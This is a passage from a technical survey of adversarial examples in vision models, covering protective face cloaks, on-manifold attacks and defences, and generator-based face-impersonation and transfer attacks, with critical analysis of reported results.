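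However, the two teams used different people. Zhong and Deng excluded anyone in MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, while Yahn and colleagues drew their 500 people from it. Most of the other methods, including every version of OPOM and AdvCloak, protect celebrities less well than ordinary people, but the plain version of FaceCloak protects them better. This suggests the new photographs were easier to protect. Yahn and colleagues also don't report how often the models failed on unmasked photographs, so some of the apparent protection may be due to photographs that were already hard to recognise.

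They also varied the number of generated pictures:

| Generated pictures | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average protection | 68.8% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% |

Variation helps up to about eight pictures, but there is no clear gain beyond 16. The generator may be repeating the same kinds of variation by then, or a single mask may not be able to benefit from more. The experiment doesn't test a mask optimised on the original photograph alone. That comparison would show how much the generator adds, which isn't obvious given that two pictures already give 68.8%.

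In the most direct test, Yahn and colleagues compared masks computed from eight generated pictures of a person with masks computed from eight real photographs of the same person. The masks from real photographs protected slightly better on the surrogate itself, but when the masks were computed on MobileNet and tested on the other five models, the two kinds did equally well. This may be because real photographs contain details that Arc2Face can't recover from an embedding and that only the surrogate responds to. The transfer test used only one surrogate, but it supports using generated pictures when real ones aren't available.

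### One cloak against personalised image generators

Someone who collects a person's photographs can also train an image generator on them to produce new pictures of that person. According to *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026), DreamBooth, a standard technique, needs only three to five photographs. It fine-tunes a diffusion model, a generator that learns to predict the noise in a picture and makes new pictures by removing noise step by step. A protective perturbation, or cloak, is meant to spoil this training so that the generator produces poor pictures or a different face.

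Earlier tools compute a cloak for each photograph. Teng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Cloak*, applied such cloaks to other photographs of the same person and found that they lost much or all of their effect. Their own method computes one cloak per person from four photographs. Like FaceCloak, it uses a generator to represent pictures that the user hasn't supplied, but it models the person through text descriptions:

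1. It fine-tunes a diffusion model on the four photographs, so that an invented word in the phrase "a photo of V* person" comes to mean this person. The model's text encoder turns the phrase into a vector.
2. Starting from this vector, it adjusts a separate copy for each photograph until the copy describes that photograph as well as possible. The four resulting vectors share the person's identity but differ in things like pose, lighting and background.
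3. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the four vectors, using their mean and standard deviation. Each vector c drawn from this distribution then describes another possible picture of the person.

To compute the cloak δ, the method draws a vector c and lets the model produce a noisy picture x_t, where t is the step in the noise-removal process. It then looks for the δ that maximises the average of

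‖n(x_t, t, c) − n(x′_t, t, c)‖²,

where n is the model's noise prediction and x′_t is the noisy picture with the cloak added. Finishing every picture before adding the cloak would take too long, so the method estimates the clean picture in one step, adds δ and puts the noise back. In the notation of Teng and colleagues, this simplifies to x′_t = x_t + √α_t · δ, where α_t approaches 1 as the noise disappears. The cloak therefore has more weight in the later, less noisy steps.

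Teng and colleagues tested the cloaks on 50 people from each of two collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, with a perturbation budget of 16. They computed each cloak from four photographs, added it to eight others and trained a generator on those eight. They also tested three earlier tools, Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC and MetaCloak, each in its original form and adapted to optimise one shared cloak over the four photographs.

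The table gives averages over three text prompts. "No face" is the share of generated pictures without a detectable face. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the detected faces and the real person, so lower values mean better protection.

| Cloak | VGGFace2, no face | VGGFace2, similarity | CelebA-HQ, no face | CelebA-HQ, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth, original | 2.7% | 0.48 | 2.0% | 0.47 |
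| Anti-DreamBooth, shared | 3.1% | 0.47 | 2.0% | 0.43 |
| SimAC, original | 2.5% | 0.49 | 2.2% | 0.45 |
| SimAC, shared | 4.2% | 0.46 | 2.2% | 0.43 |
| MetaCloak, original | 2.7% | 0.46 | 2.4% | 0.44 |
| MetaCloak, shared | 3.0% | 0.46 | 2.7% | 0.42 |
| ID-Cloak | 21.0% | 0.36 | 6.4% | 0.39 |

ID-Cloak has the best averages, but most of the generated pictures still contain a face. Its advantage is also smaller on CelebA-HQ. With the simplest prompt on that dataset, "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the invented word, its similarity was 0.48, compared with 0.42 for the shared MetaCloak. Teng and colleagues give no figures for generators trained on uncloaked photographs, so their results rank the methods without showing how much protection any of them provides.

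The Gaussian distribution contributes little. On VGGFace2, optimising a cloak directly on the four photographs left 3.5% of the generated pictures without a face. Using the new objective with a single vector for the person raised this to 18.6%, and replacing the vector with the distribution raised it to 21.0%. The similarity was 0.364 with either the vector or the distribution. Even with one vector, the model produces different pictures from different random noise, which may supply most of the useful variation. The exact shape of the set representing a person also mattered little for OPOM.

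How ID-Cloak updates the cloak matters more. It combines gradients from ten small batches of pictures before each update. Without this step, only 10.9% of the generated pictures had no face.

The cloak also worked against two other ways of personalising a generator, but transfer between generators was uneven. When Teng and colleagues computed cloaks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained version 1.5 on the cloaked photographs, the share of pictures without a face rose from 14.3% to 42.6% for the plainest prompt but fell from 22.8% to 1.2% for a prompt asking for a DSLR portrait. They describe the loss of protection as slight, which is true of most of their measures but not of the drop for the DSLR prompt.

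Later work has generally not adopted one cloak per person. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (July 2026) defines the task as adding a perturbation to each image before sharing it. *No Way To Steal My Face* (October 2026) extends protection to generators that copy a face from its embedding without fine-tuning. It reports that protection computed on one diffusion model carries over to unfamiliar generators and datasets, which is different from reusing one cloak on new photographs. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) also protects each image separately, but needs only one 50-step run of the diffusion model to do so. This speed weakens the case for a shared cloak, as it does with AdvFaces in face recognition.

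## Adversarial examples on a known data manifold

FaceCloak and ID-Cloak rely on generators that only approximate the set of real faces, and nobody can measure exactly how good the approximation is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) avoided this problem by creating images whose data manifold they knew exactly. They could then check whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and look for others that stay on it.

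### FONTS and the learned manifolds

The set, called FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, at 28 by 28 pixels. A program picks a letter and a typeface, then shifts, slants, scales and rotates the letter by random amounts. The letter, the typeface and these amounts are the latent variables, and an image is on the manifold if the program can produce it. The image changes smoothly with the amounts, so an attacker can compute the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to the slant as easily as with respect to a pixel.

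The team also used three sets of real images: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces). They approximated the manifolds of these sets by training an encoder network and a decoder network for each class. The encoder turns an image into a short latent vector, and the decoder turns the vector back into an image.

### Two attack objectives

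Let x be an image with the label y, z its latent vector and dec the function that turns latent vectors into images. Stutz and colleagues computed both kinds of attack by projected gradient steps:

| | Pixel-space attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise L(f(x + δ), y) | maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) |
| Limit | every entry of δ between −ε and ε | every entry of ζ between −η and η |
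| Possible results | any image close to x | only images the decoder can produce |
| What preserves the true label | a small ε | a decoder that produces only class y |

The last row matters because small steps on the manifold can change what an image shows. A handwritten 3 can turn into an 8 by way of plausible digits, and an attack that followed this path would only have drawn an 8. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image x̃ on the manifold that the classifier gets wrong, although y is still its most probable label under the true data distribution:

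f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

For FONTS, the attack keeps the letter fixed, so an A remains an A however much it slants. A learned decoder for 3s might occasionally produce an image that a person would read as an 8, so the attack preserves the class only as well as the decoder has learned it.

Both ε and η were 0.3, but the two limits aren't comparable. For pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.3 is about 76 on the usual 0–255 scale, far more than the 8 or 16 typical of attacks on faces. A latent step of η = 0.3 may change many pixels a lot and others hardly at all.

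### Distance from the manifold

For each pixel-space adversarial example on FONTS, the team searched for the nearest image that the program could produce with the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original image, so the distance from the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. If a perturbation δ makes an angle θ with a flat manifold, the perturbed image is ‖δ‖ sin θ away from the manifold, which is close to ‖δ‖ only if θ is close to 90 degrees. Ordinary adversarial examples therefore leave the manifold almost at right angles. The team found the same result on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

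Random noise would also leave the manifold almost at right angles, so we can learn little about the classifier from the angle. With n pixel values and a manifold of k dimensions, a random perturbation has only about √(k/n) of its length along the manifold. For a 784-pixel image in which six quantities can vary, that is 9%, and the noise moves the image away from the manifold by 99.6% of the noise's length. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) also stress, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, how many directions lead off a low-dimensional manifold.

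Latent-space attacks also succeeded on both the known manifold and the learned ones, but they were harder to find. Leaving the manifold therefore can't fully explain adversarial examples.

### On-manifold attacks and test error

An on-manifold adversarial example could have appeared in the test set, so Stutz and colleagues call such examples generalisation errors. To test this view, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. The test error and the success rate of latent-space attacks fell together as the number of training images increased. The success rate of pixel-space attacks barely depended on the test error. They concluded that accuracy and resistance to ordinary attacks do not necessarily conflict, contrary to what some researchers had argued.

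How strongly test error limits on-manifold robustness depends on the manifold's dimension. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a case simple enough for a proof, in which each of two classes is the surface of a sphere. If a classifier gets a share μ of a sphere of radius 1 wrong, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

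Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in a thousand puts the nearest error within about 0.14 on average, and an error rate of one in a million puts it within about 0.21. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Making the classifier a thousand times more accurate thus moves the guaranteed error only about one and a half times as far away. FONTS has far fewer dimensions, so better accuracy can give much more protection there.

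On-manifold adversarial training uses the latent-space attack to improve the classifier. At each step, the attack finds the change ζ that raises the loss most, and the classifier trains on dec(z + ζ) with the correct label. This resembles the common practice of adding randomly slanted and rotated copies to the training set, except that the attack selects the slant and rotation that raise the loss most. This training lowered the test error. The benefit depends on the decoder, since the attack can't generate examples of real images that the decoder is unable to produce.

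On-manifold training doesn't replace ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for pixel-space attacks. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines the two. Its training and test images come from a version of StyleGAN, a face and object generator, that was fitted to ImageNet photographs. The manifold is therefore known again, but the images are much more complex than letters. The combined training gave some robustness to pixel-space attacks, latent-space attacks and kinds of attack absent from training.

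### Reusing a latent change on another image

Stutz and colleagues computed a separate ζ for each image and did not report testing any ζ on other images. Their results therefore don't show whether an on-manifold change found for one image works on another.

A latent perturbation might carry over to other images because a latent direction such as slant or boldness changes every letter in the same way, whereas the pixel pattern that slants one particular A would only smudge a B. If a classifier has trouble with letters that lean to the right, increasing the rightward slant could fool it on many letters.

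But the letters start with different slants. Suppose that slants are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and that the classifier fails above 0.45, which gives it a test error of 5%. Adding 0.3 moves a letter from 0.2 to 0.5, where the classifier fails, but it moves another from −0.3 to 0, where the letter is upright and easy to read. Only the 5% of letters that start between 0.15 and 0.2 land in the weak region between 0.45 and 0.5. Another 30% end up beyond 0.5, with slants that the program never produces.

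Both figures are 5% because adding the same amount to evenly spread values shifts them without bunching them together. The share that lands in the weak region therefore can't exceed the share that was already there. A reusable change can fool an accurate classifier on many images only by pushing them towards unusual or unseen ones.

Learned latent spaces usually have vectors that follow a normal distribution, which is less strict. If the classifier gets a share e of the decoder's images wrong, a fixed latent change of length r makes it wrong on at most

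Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r)

of them, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For e = 2%, the limit is 15% with r = 1, 48% with r = 2 and 83% with r = 3. In a latent space of ten dimensions, a typical vector has a length of about 3.2, so the last of these changes is nearly as long as the vector itself.

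The same expression is also the minimum guaranteed to an attacker who can choose a separate change of length r for each image, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions. One shared latent change can therefore at best equal this minimum, and only if a single latent direction accounts for all the errors. Universal perturbations in pixel space are not subject to this limit because they leave the manifold, which may be why a faint pattern could fool ImageNet classifiers on most photographs.

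If each class has its own learned decoder, the third latent coordinate might control slant for one class and thickness for another, so there is no reason to expect a change to carry over between classes. A single learned coordinate can also mix several properties. FONTS would be a good dataset for testing whether changes carry over, by adding the ζ computed for one letter to the latent vectors of others and comparing the result with random changes of the same length.

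### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) uses the manifold to propose an explanation of how training puts the decision boundary so close to every image, whereas Stutz and colleagues asked where adversarial examples lie.

The image manifold can be thought of as a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with clusters of cat and guacamole images alternating across it. According to the model, the boundary between the classes becomes a second sheet that lies almost flat against the first, rather than forming vertical walls around the clusters. Training first pulls the boundary towards the manifold, usually quickly, and then slowly presses shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. Everything above the boundary is classified as a cat.

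This is easier for the network than building walls, because it can use the vertical dimension, along which no training image constrains its output. A steep vertical gradient lets the dimples stay shallow, but it also means that moving any cat image a tiny distance down can change its label to "guacamole". The new image looks nothing like guacamole because the move is perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole pictures.

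The model also offers an explanation for the result of the learnability test, in which a network trained on perturbed and deliberately mislabelled images still recognises unmodified ones. Suppose the first network's boundary lies ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and labels it guacamole, and moves each guacamole up by 2ε and labels it cat. A second network trained on these images has to place its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole. If it also leaves a gap of ε, its boundary is in the same place as the first network's, so the second network classifies the original photographs correctly.

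### Testing the dimples

Shamir and colleagues first trained small two-layer networks on points along a line in two dimensions and on a flat sheet in three. In both cases, the decision boundary moved close to the points within a few passes over the data and then developed dimples. The gradients at the training points were almost perpendicular to the line or sheet, and chance would not explain this in so few dimensions.

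These steep gradients may have a simpler cause, however. Gradient descent changes the first layer's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a flat space through the origin, these updates don't change the part of the weights perpendicular to that space, which keeps its random starting value unless some other rule shrinks it. The steep gradients could then be left over from the start of training rather than developed because they help the network. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites later theoretical work that links vulnerability to the gap between the data's dimension and the input's.

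For real images, the team tracked the average distance between CIFAR-10 test images and the decision boundary of a ResNet-50 network during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, although it was already small at the start.

They also approximated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce images. They measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay along this manifold, and how much further an attack had to go when every step stayed on it. The first two columns of figures give the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part, so a higher value means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. The last column gives the distance the on-manifold attack needed, as a multiple of the distance an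 unrestricted attack needed.

| Images | Adversarial perturbation | Random perturbation | Distance on the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.68 | 7.00 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 5.50 | 6.48 | 5.70 |

Compared with unrestricted attacks, on-manifold attacks had to move the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far, while off-manifold attacks had to move it only 1% to 3% farther. On-manifold changes opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or coloured a plane and shortened its wings to make a bird, while off-manifold changes looked like faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold changes were too small to alter the picture noticeably.

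These measurements give the dimpled manifold model less support than they seem to. The adversarial perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than random noise only on CIFAR-10, and were less perpendicular on MNIST and ImageNet. The longer distances on the manifold follow almost automatically if the network's scores change roughly linearly over such short distances, as the team assumes. The last column is close to the first, as it has to be under that assumption.

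Shamir and colleagues also point out that the on-manifold part of a perturbation accounted for only 8%, 4% and 2% of its effect on the scores. A gradient in a random direction would give about 2%, 4% and 2%, because the approximate manifolds span so few of the available dimensions. The results for real images are therefore compatible with the dimpled manifold model, but also with a network unaffected by where the manifold is.

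*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) notes that the learnability results challenge accounts that treat off-manifold perturbations as meaningless artefacts. Shamir and colleagues regard the two views as complementary and take the off-manifold directions to correspond to the features that people don't notice.

Their geometric explanation of the learnability test also has a problem. Researchers have built adversarial examples that fool the original network almost every time but hardly transfer to new networks, and new networks trained on them learn nothing useful. These images cross the boundary too, so on the dimpled account a new network should learn as much from them as from other adversarial examples. What a new network learns must therefore depend on something about the perturbation besides which side of the boundary it reaches.

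The two views also describe adversarial training differently. In the dimpled model, it mainly deepens the dimples, which lengthens the path off the manifold and turns the gradient more towards the manifold. In the feature view, the network learns to rely on different features. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that adversarial training aligns gradients with the data manifold, but this would be expected under either view.

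Shamir and colleagues name the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers as the main open problem. In their model, the decision boundaries of different networks all lie close to the same manifold, which would explain why every network is vulnerable. It doesn't explain why the same perturbation often works on several networks, because thousands of directions lead off the manifold and each network's output could change most steeply along a different one.

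The model also doesn't fully explain transfer across images. If the manifold were a flat sheet with a single vertical direction, the same downward push would fool the network on every cat image. In real pixel space, the manifold curves and has many perpendicular directions, and the model doesn't specify how far neighbouring images share the direction in which the network's output changes most steeply.

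### The Robust Manifold Defense

If attacks usually leave the manifold, a natural defence is to move every input back onto it before classification. Defense-GAN does this by searching for the latent vector whose generated image is closest to the input, then classifying that image. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) showed that this defence fails because the manifold itself contains adversarial examples.

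Their attack looks for two latent vectors, z and z′, that solve

maximise L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ a fixed limit,

where G is the generator and C the classifier. The attacker looks for two generated images that are nearly alike but get very different answers, and neither has to be near a photograph that anyone took. Unlike the method of Stutz and colleagues, this one has no separate decoder for each class. The true label stays the same only because the two images are so close.

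To attack Defense-GAN on an MNIST digit, the team kept the digit fixed and searched for one latent vector whose image was close to the digit but misclassified. Defense-GAN doesn't recover the same latent vector each time, so they averaged the loss over random noise to find images that still worked after small shifts. Defense-GAN's developers had claimed 96% accuracy under attack, and an earlier attack had reduced it to 55%. The latent search reduced it to 3% with the same perturbation budget.

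Jalal and colleagues then used the pairs for training. They started with a network that had undergone ordinary adversarial training. They adjusted it once to give more similar answers to the two images in each of 50 pairs, then continued ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data. They repeated these two steps about ten times. The table gives the accuracy on attacked MNIST test digits for two limits on the length of the perturbation. TRADES was the strongest earlier method.

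| Training | Length up to 1.5 | Length up to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| With latent pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

Ordinary adversarial training had reached 100% on the attacked training digits but levelled off at about 90% on the test digits, so it had overfitted to its training images. The generated pairs probably helped because they came from elsewhere on the manifold. The very small drop between the two limits calls for some caution, because networks sometimes resist gradient attacks by making the gradient uninformative, and the table covers only gradient attacks.

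The method also depends on the generator. Training on too many pairs made the classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts, sometimes until it did no better than guessing. On CelebA, a classifier that labelled faces as male or female gave different answers for 57% of the sufficiently similar pairs, and for 22% after training on such pairs. But the complete system first replaces each input with the nearest image it can generate. None of the first set of faces fooled it, because this step did not recover them exactly.

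### Tests on larger models

The experiments on FONTS and MNIST used small networks and tiny pictures. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined larger models by measuring the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from images of random noise, changed each one until the network was confident, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. One of their measures was

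(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances of the images along perpendicular directions. It equals the number of dimensions if the images vary equally in all of them, and 1 if they vary in only one.

The images that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 assigned to one class spanned more than 130,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. For CLIP, the images matching a text prompt spanned more than 135,000, even when the prompt was gibberish. Natural photographs of one kind of thing spanned about 20. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the images a network labels "cat" span so many dimensions that any image is close to one of them. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance from a random point to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension increases from a few to all 3,072. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes resisted attacks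 better.

This fits the dimpled manifold model, in which networks classify vast regions off the manifold as cats. The exact numbers are less convincing, because the starting noise already varies equally in every dimension, and the finished images will keep most of that variation if a short move is enough to make a network confident. More robust networks may need longer moves, which could produce part of the correlation across the 18 networks. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people still see a cat in a slightly noisy cat picture, so the set of images that people would call a cat also extends in every pixel direction.

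*GeoDetect* (2026) looks for the same effect in CLIP's embeddings, the vectors it computes from images. Adversarial images made from photographs in ImageNet-V2, a newer test set, had embeddings with unusually large components in directions where those of ordinary photographs are usually small. This difference can be used to detect attacks. The result also extends the off-manifold finding to a large model, although the manifold here is made up of embeddings instead of pixels.

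*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes failed transfer between models to perturbations that drift off the manifold and exploit quirks of the surrogate model. At each step, its method applies an operation meant to pull the image back towards the manifold before the surrogate processes it. This operation can be as simple as resizing the image or reducing the number of colour levels. Such operations remove fine detail whether or not it lies off the manifold, so any gain in transfer could come from making the perturbation coarser.

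## Face attacks found in the latent space of a generator

If perturbations fail on other models because they drift off the manifold, an attacker could take the adversarial pattern from a generative model instead. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) does this with GenAP, an attack that searches the latent space of a face generator for a patch that makes one person pass as another. An adversarial patch changes only a small region of the image but can change it a lot. In GenAP, that region is the area of either an eyeglass frame or a respirator.

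### Pixel patches that overfit the surrogate

Let x_s be the attacker's photograph, x_t the target's, g the surrogate's embedding and M a mask that is 1 inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere. To impersonate the target, the attacker looks for the patch p that solves

minimise ‖g(x_s ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M) − g(x_t)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Xiao and colleagues first optimised the patch pixel by pixel, using momentum, random image transformations and smoothed gradients, all of which had helped ordinary perturbations transfer across models. Two results made them suspect that the patches still overfitted the surrogate model.

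A patch's success on other models depended on the starting point. With ArcFace as the surrogate and CosFace as the model under attack, starting from the target's face instead of the attacker's raised the success rate from 36.8% to 49.8%. Both versions fooled ArcFace on every pair of photographs, so results on the surrogate couldn't show which would work better on CosFace.

Success on other models rose and then fell as the limit on how far each pixel value could change increased, with the best results at a limit of about 40. A looser limit allows every patch that a tighter one does, so past that point the search must have been finding patches that worked better on the surrogate but worse on other models.

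The comparison of starting points is less conclusive because the limit applies to changes from the starting image, so the two searches covered different patches. But a search without a limit covers both sets of patches and still did worse than the search limited to 40, which supports the diagnosis.

### Capacity and regularity

GenAP replaces the patch p with h(s), where h is a pretrained face generator, and optimises the latent vector s. Only the part of the generated face inside the patch region appears in the final image. That image as a whole is not an on-manifold example in the sense of Stutz and colleagues, because a strip of one face pasted over another is not a plausible photograph.

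Xiao and colleagues argue that the generator needs both capacity and regularity. Capacity means enough freedom to produce a patch that fools the surrogate, and regularity means that different models respond to the generator's patches in similar ways. Face-like features should provide regularity because every face recognition model learns to use eyes and eyebrows, while different models may respond differently to fine noise.

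They tested the attack on 400 pairs of different people from each of two collections, CelebA-HQ and LFW. The table gives impersonation rates, in percent, for the eyeglass region on CelebA-HQ. "Pasted eyes" means copying that region from the target's photograph without optimisation.

| Surrogate and tested model | Pasted eyes | Pixels, from attacker's face | Pixels, from target's face | GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
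| ArcFace, CosFace | 37.0 | 36.8 | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| ArcFace, FaceNet | 30.0 | 27.3 | 34.3 | 46.3 |
| CosFace, ArcFace | 47.3 | 45.5 | 52.5 | 65.8 |
| CosFace, FaceNet | 30.0 | 37.3 | 41.8 | 52.5 |
| FaceNet, ArcFace | 47.3 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| FaceNet, CosFace | 37.0 | 22.0 | 33.0 | 24.5 |

With ArcFace or CosFace as the surrogate, GenAP beat the better pixel attack by 8.5 to 13.3 percentage points. With FaceNet as the surrogate, it did worse than that attack and much worse than pasting in the target's eyes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that GenAP clearly outperforms pasting, but it did so with only two of the three surrogates.

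Pasting in the target's eyes is enough to pass in 30% to 47% of cases, so part of GenAP's success may come from presenting the model with features that resemble the target's.

GenAP's lead was larger for dodging. With ArcFace as the surrogate, it succeeded on CosFace in 61.0% of cases, compared with 29.8% for pixel patches, and on the commercial service Face++ in 79.8%, compared with 16.3%. However, the listed settings put no effective limit on the pixel patches in the dodging tests. Pixel patches had overfitted under this setting in impersonation, so a tighter limit might have narrowed the gap.

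Xiao and colleagues tested the two conditions by changing the generator and its latent space. Their main generator, StyleGAN2, converts a random vector in a latent space called Z to a vector in a second space, W. In a third space, W+, each layer of the generator can receive its own W vector. Separate noise inputs control fine details. The table gives impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ, in percent, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

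| Generator | Latent space | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, untrained | W+ and noise | 26.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| StyleGAN2, trained on cars | W+ and noise | 98.5 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W+ and noise | 100 | 58.3 | 46.3 |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W+ | 100 | 57.5 | 46.3 |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W | 95.8 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | Z | 41.8 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
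| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | noise | 20.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| ProGAN, trained on faces | its only space | 67.5 | 23.8 | 21.3 |

The car generator gives the clearest evidence that restricting the search to a low-dimensional set of images is not enough for patches to transfer, and that the images must also contain features relevant to the task. Its patches could fool the surrogate on almost every pair, but they transferred far less well than ordinary pixel patches.

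The evidence on capacity is weaker. The attack took only 100 steps with a step size of 0.01, so it could not move far from its random start. The poor result in Z may partly reflect this short search rather than a shortage of suitable faces. W+ also lets the generator combine features in ways that no single Z vector would produce. The attack did best in this space, where the generated faces are less constrained to be plausible, which suggests that face-like features matter more than staying exactly on the manifold.

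Except for one small physical test, these experiments measure transfer only across models, because each patch is made for one photograph of the attacker and one of the target and tested on the same two. In the physical test, a volunteer wore printed eyeglasses made for three targets, and the team checked 100 video frames. The GenAP eyeglasses gave a higher average similarity to the target than the pixel eyeglasses in five of six combinations of target and model. The test covered only one person facing a camera, and the team reported no success rates for it.

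Later face attacks use diffusion models and change the whole face. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) trains a small add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion for each pair of source and target photographs. It uses three face recognition models as surrogates and a fourth for testing. Averaged over four tested models and two photograph collections, the attack succeeded in 84.9% of cases, compared with 4.3% for unaltered photographs. On FaceNet the rate was 62.6%, below the 68.2% and 64.1% of DiffAIM, an earlier diffusion attack. Because each add-on is specific to one pair, this too tests transfer across models.

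### The Latent Transfer Attack

The same approach can work without a generator trained for one subject. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, attack ordinary image classifiers using the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, which can compress and reconstruct photographs of almost anything. Starting from the latent code of the photograph x, the attack looks for a new code z that solves

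maximise E_t[L(f(t(dec(z))), y)] − λ · mean_i max(0, |dec(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε).

The first term is the surrogate's average loss over random transformations t, which resize and crop the decoded image. The second penalizes only pixel changes larger than ε. The attack can't clip the pixels to the budget and re-encode the result, because this would disturb the latent code.

The decoder and the classifiers use different image sizes, so the random transformations keep the attack from depending on one exact size. Repeated updates can build up small local artefacts in the latent code. The method runs for 150 steps and suppresses these artefacts by blurring the difference between the current and original codes every ten steps.

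Shaar and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table below gives average success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, on four other convolutional networks and four vision transformers. Unlike the published averages, these exclude the surrogate itself. The typical pixel change is the root-mean-square change on the 0–255 scale, calculated from the published image quality scores. The earlier diffusion attack in the last row is a different method from Ahmadieh and Karimian's face attack of the same name.

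| Attack | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Typical pixel change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 19.7 | 38.1 s |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 11.5 | 22.7 s |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 11.5 | 2.2 s |
| DiffAttack (earlier method) | 50.0% | 41.9% | 17.4 | 68.4 s |

The latent attack's advantage came entirely from the transformers, whose architecture differs most from the surrogate's. On convolutional networks, two of the pixel-based methods did slightly better. Against five defences, several of which try to clean the image before classification, the latent attack succeeded in 70.8% of cases on average, compared with 47.9% for the best alternative.

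But the attack changed the images much more than its budget of ε = 16 suggests. If no pixel value had changed by more than 16, the root-mean-square change could not have exceeded 16. It was about 20 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and about 29 with VGG-16, the surrogate that gave the highest success rates.

The penalty is too weak to prevent this. With λ = 10, exceeding the budget by an average of 10 steps adds a penalty of only 10 × 10/255 ≈ 0.4, while the classification loss can rise by several units. When Shaar and colleagues varied ε from 4 to 32, the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. The budget probably hardly constrained the attack, although they take this as a sign that smaller budgets work about as well.

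Some of the change comes from encoding and decoding the photograph rather than from the attack. When the code is left unaltered, these steps still produce a typical pixel change of about 13, though this causes few errors.

The changes are easy to see. Eight people were asked whether individual images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of those altered by the latent attack. The figure was 11.5% for P2FA and 57.0% for the earlier diffusion attack.

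Blurring the latent change makes the attack less visible but also weaker. The average success rate, including the surrogate, was 96.8% without blurring, random transformations or the penalty. Blurring alone reduced it to 82.0%, and adding the random transformations raised it to 90.3%.

Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to the smooth, coarse patterns that the decoder produces. Their measurements confirm that the perturbations are unusually coarse, but the latent attack also makes larger changes than the pixel attacks. Testing a pixel attack with equally large and coarse perturbations would show whether the latent space adds anything else. As with GenAP, each result applies to one image, and the team did not report testing a latent change on another photograph.

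### One generated patch on many faces

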